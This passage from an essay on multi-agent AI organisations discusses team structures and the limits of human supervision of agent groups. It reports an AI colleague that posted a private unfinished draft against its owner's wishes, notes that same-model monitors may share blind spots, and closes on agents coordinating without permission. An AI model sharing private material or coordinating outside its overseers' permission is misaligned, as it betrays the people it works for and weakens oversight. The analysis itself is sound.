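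In another test, Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure was better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points. A model could presumably learn to choose the structure itself, but until it does so reliably, someone has to choose for it.

Within two months, Mollick (2026) qualified the October view in *The Organizational AI Gap*, calling AI "a single-player technology", good at working for one person but poor at fitting into a company. Google researchers had placed an AI colleague on more than 20 human teams for five months. It got a lot of work done, but it took minor problems to senior people and once posted a link to an unfinished draft that its owner wanted kept private. Mollick thinks models don't recognise who gets to decide, and that workers can't tell whether an AI colleague is loyal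 to them, their boss or the company. Agents may therefore learn to organise one another well before they learn to work inside a human organisation.

### The limit set by human supervision

Even if agents needed no managers to get work done, people would still have to know what the agents were doing. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that a person can properly supervise only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". Davenport argues that beyond that size no person or group of people could keep track of everything, and that governments should outlaw large swarms.

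The figure of ten is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the right number must depend on the work. Someone might easily supervise 50 agents that each submit one report a day, but fail to keep up with three that rewrite the same program every few minutes. Davenport is clearly right that nobody can follow everything a very large group does. A person reading one message a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 22 working years to get through the Navier–Stokes agents' 2.7 million messages.

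Managers of people don't read everything either. They check results, sample the work and rely on subordinates to report problems. Checking results works well for a proof but doesn't show how the agents reached the result. Sampling can miss a rare but serious action. The remaining option is to have agents supervise other agents. Davenport says Google DeepMind researchers favour this but admit that nobody has worked out how to do it. A particular danger is that a monitor running on the same model as the workers may overlook the same things.

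Patel expects AI to remove the conflict of interest inside the firm but foresees a worse one between AI executives, who would know everything about the company, and its shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that laws on finance, health and transport may continue to require human oversight, which would keep some decisions decentralised even where central control was cheaper. A company might then have to limit its groups of agents to a size that people can supervise, even if the agents could coordinate in much larger ones.

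Supervisors can't assume that they see all the coordination either, because agents have also coordinated without permission.
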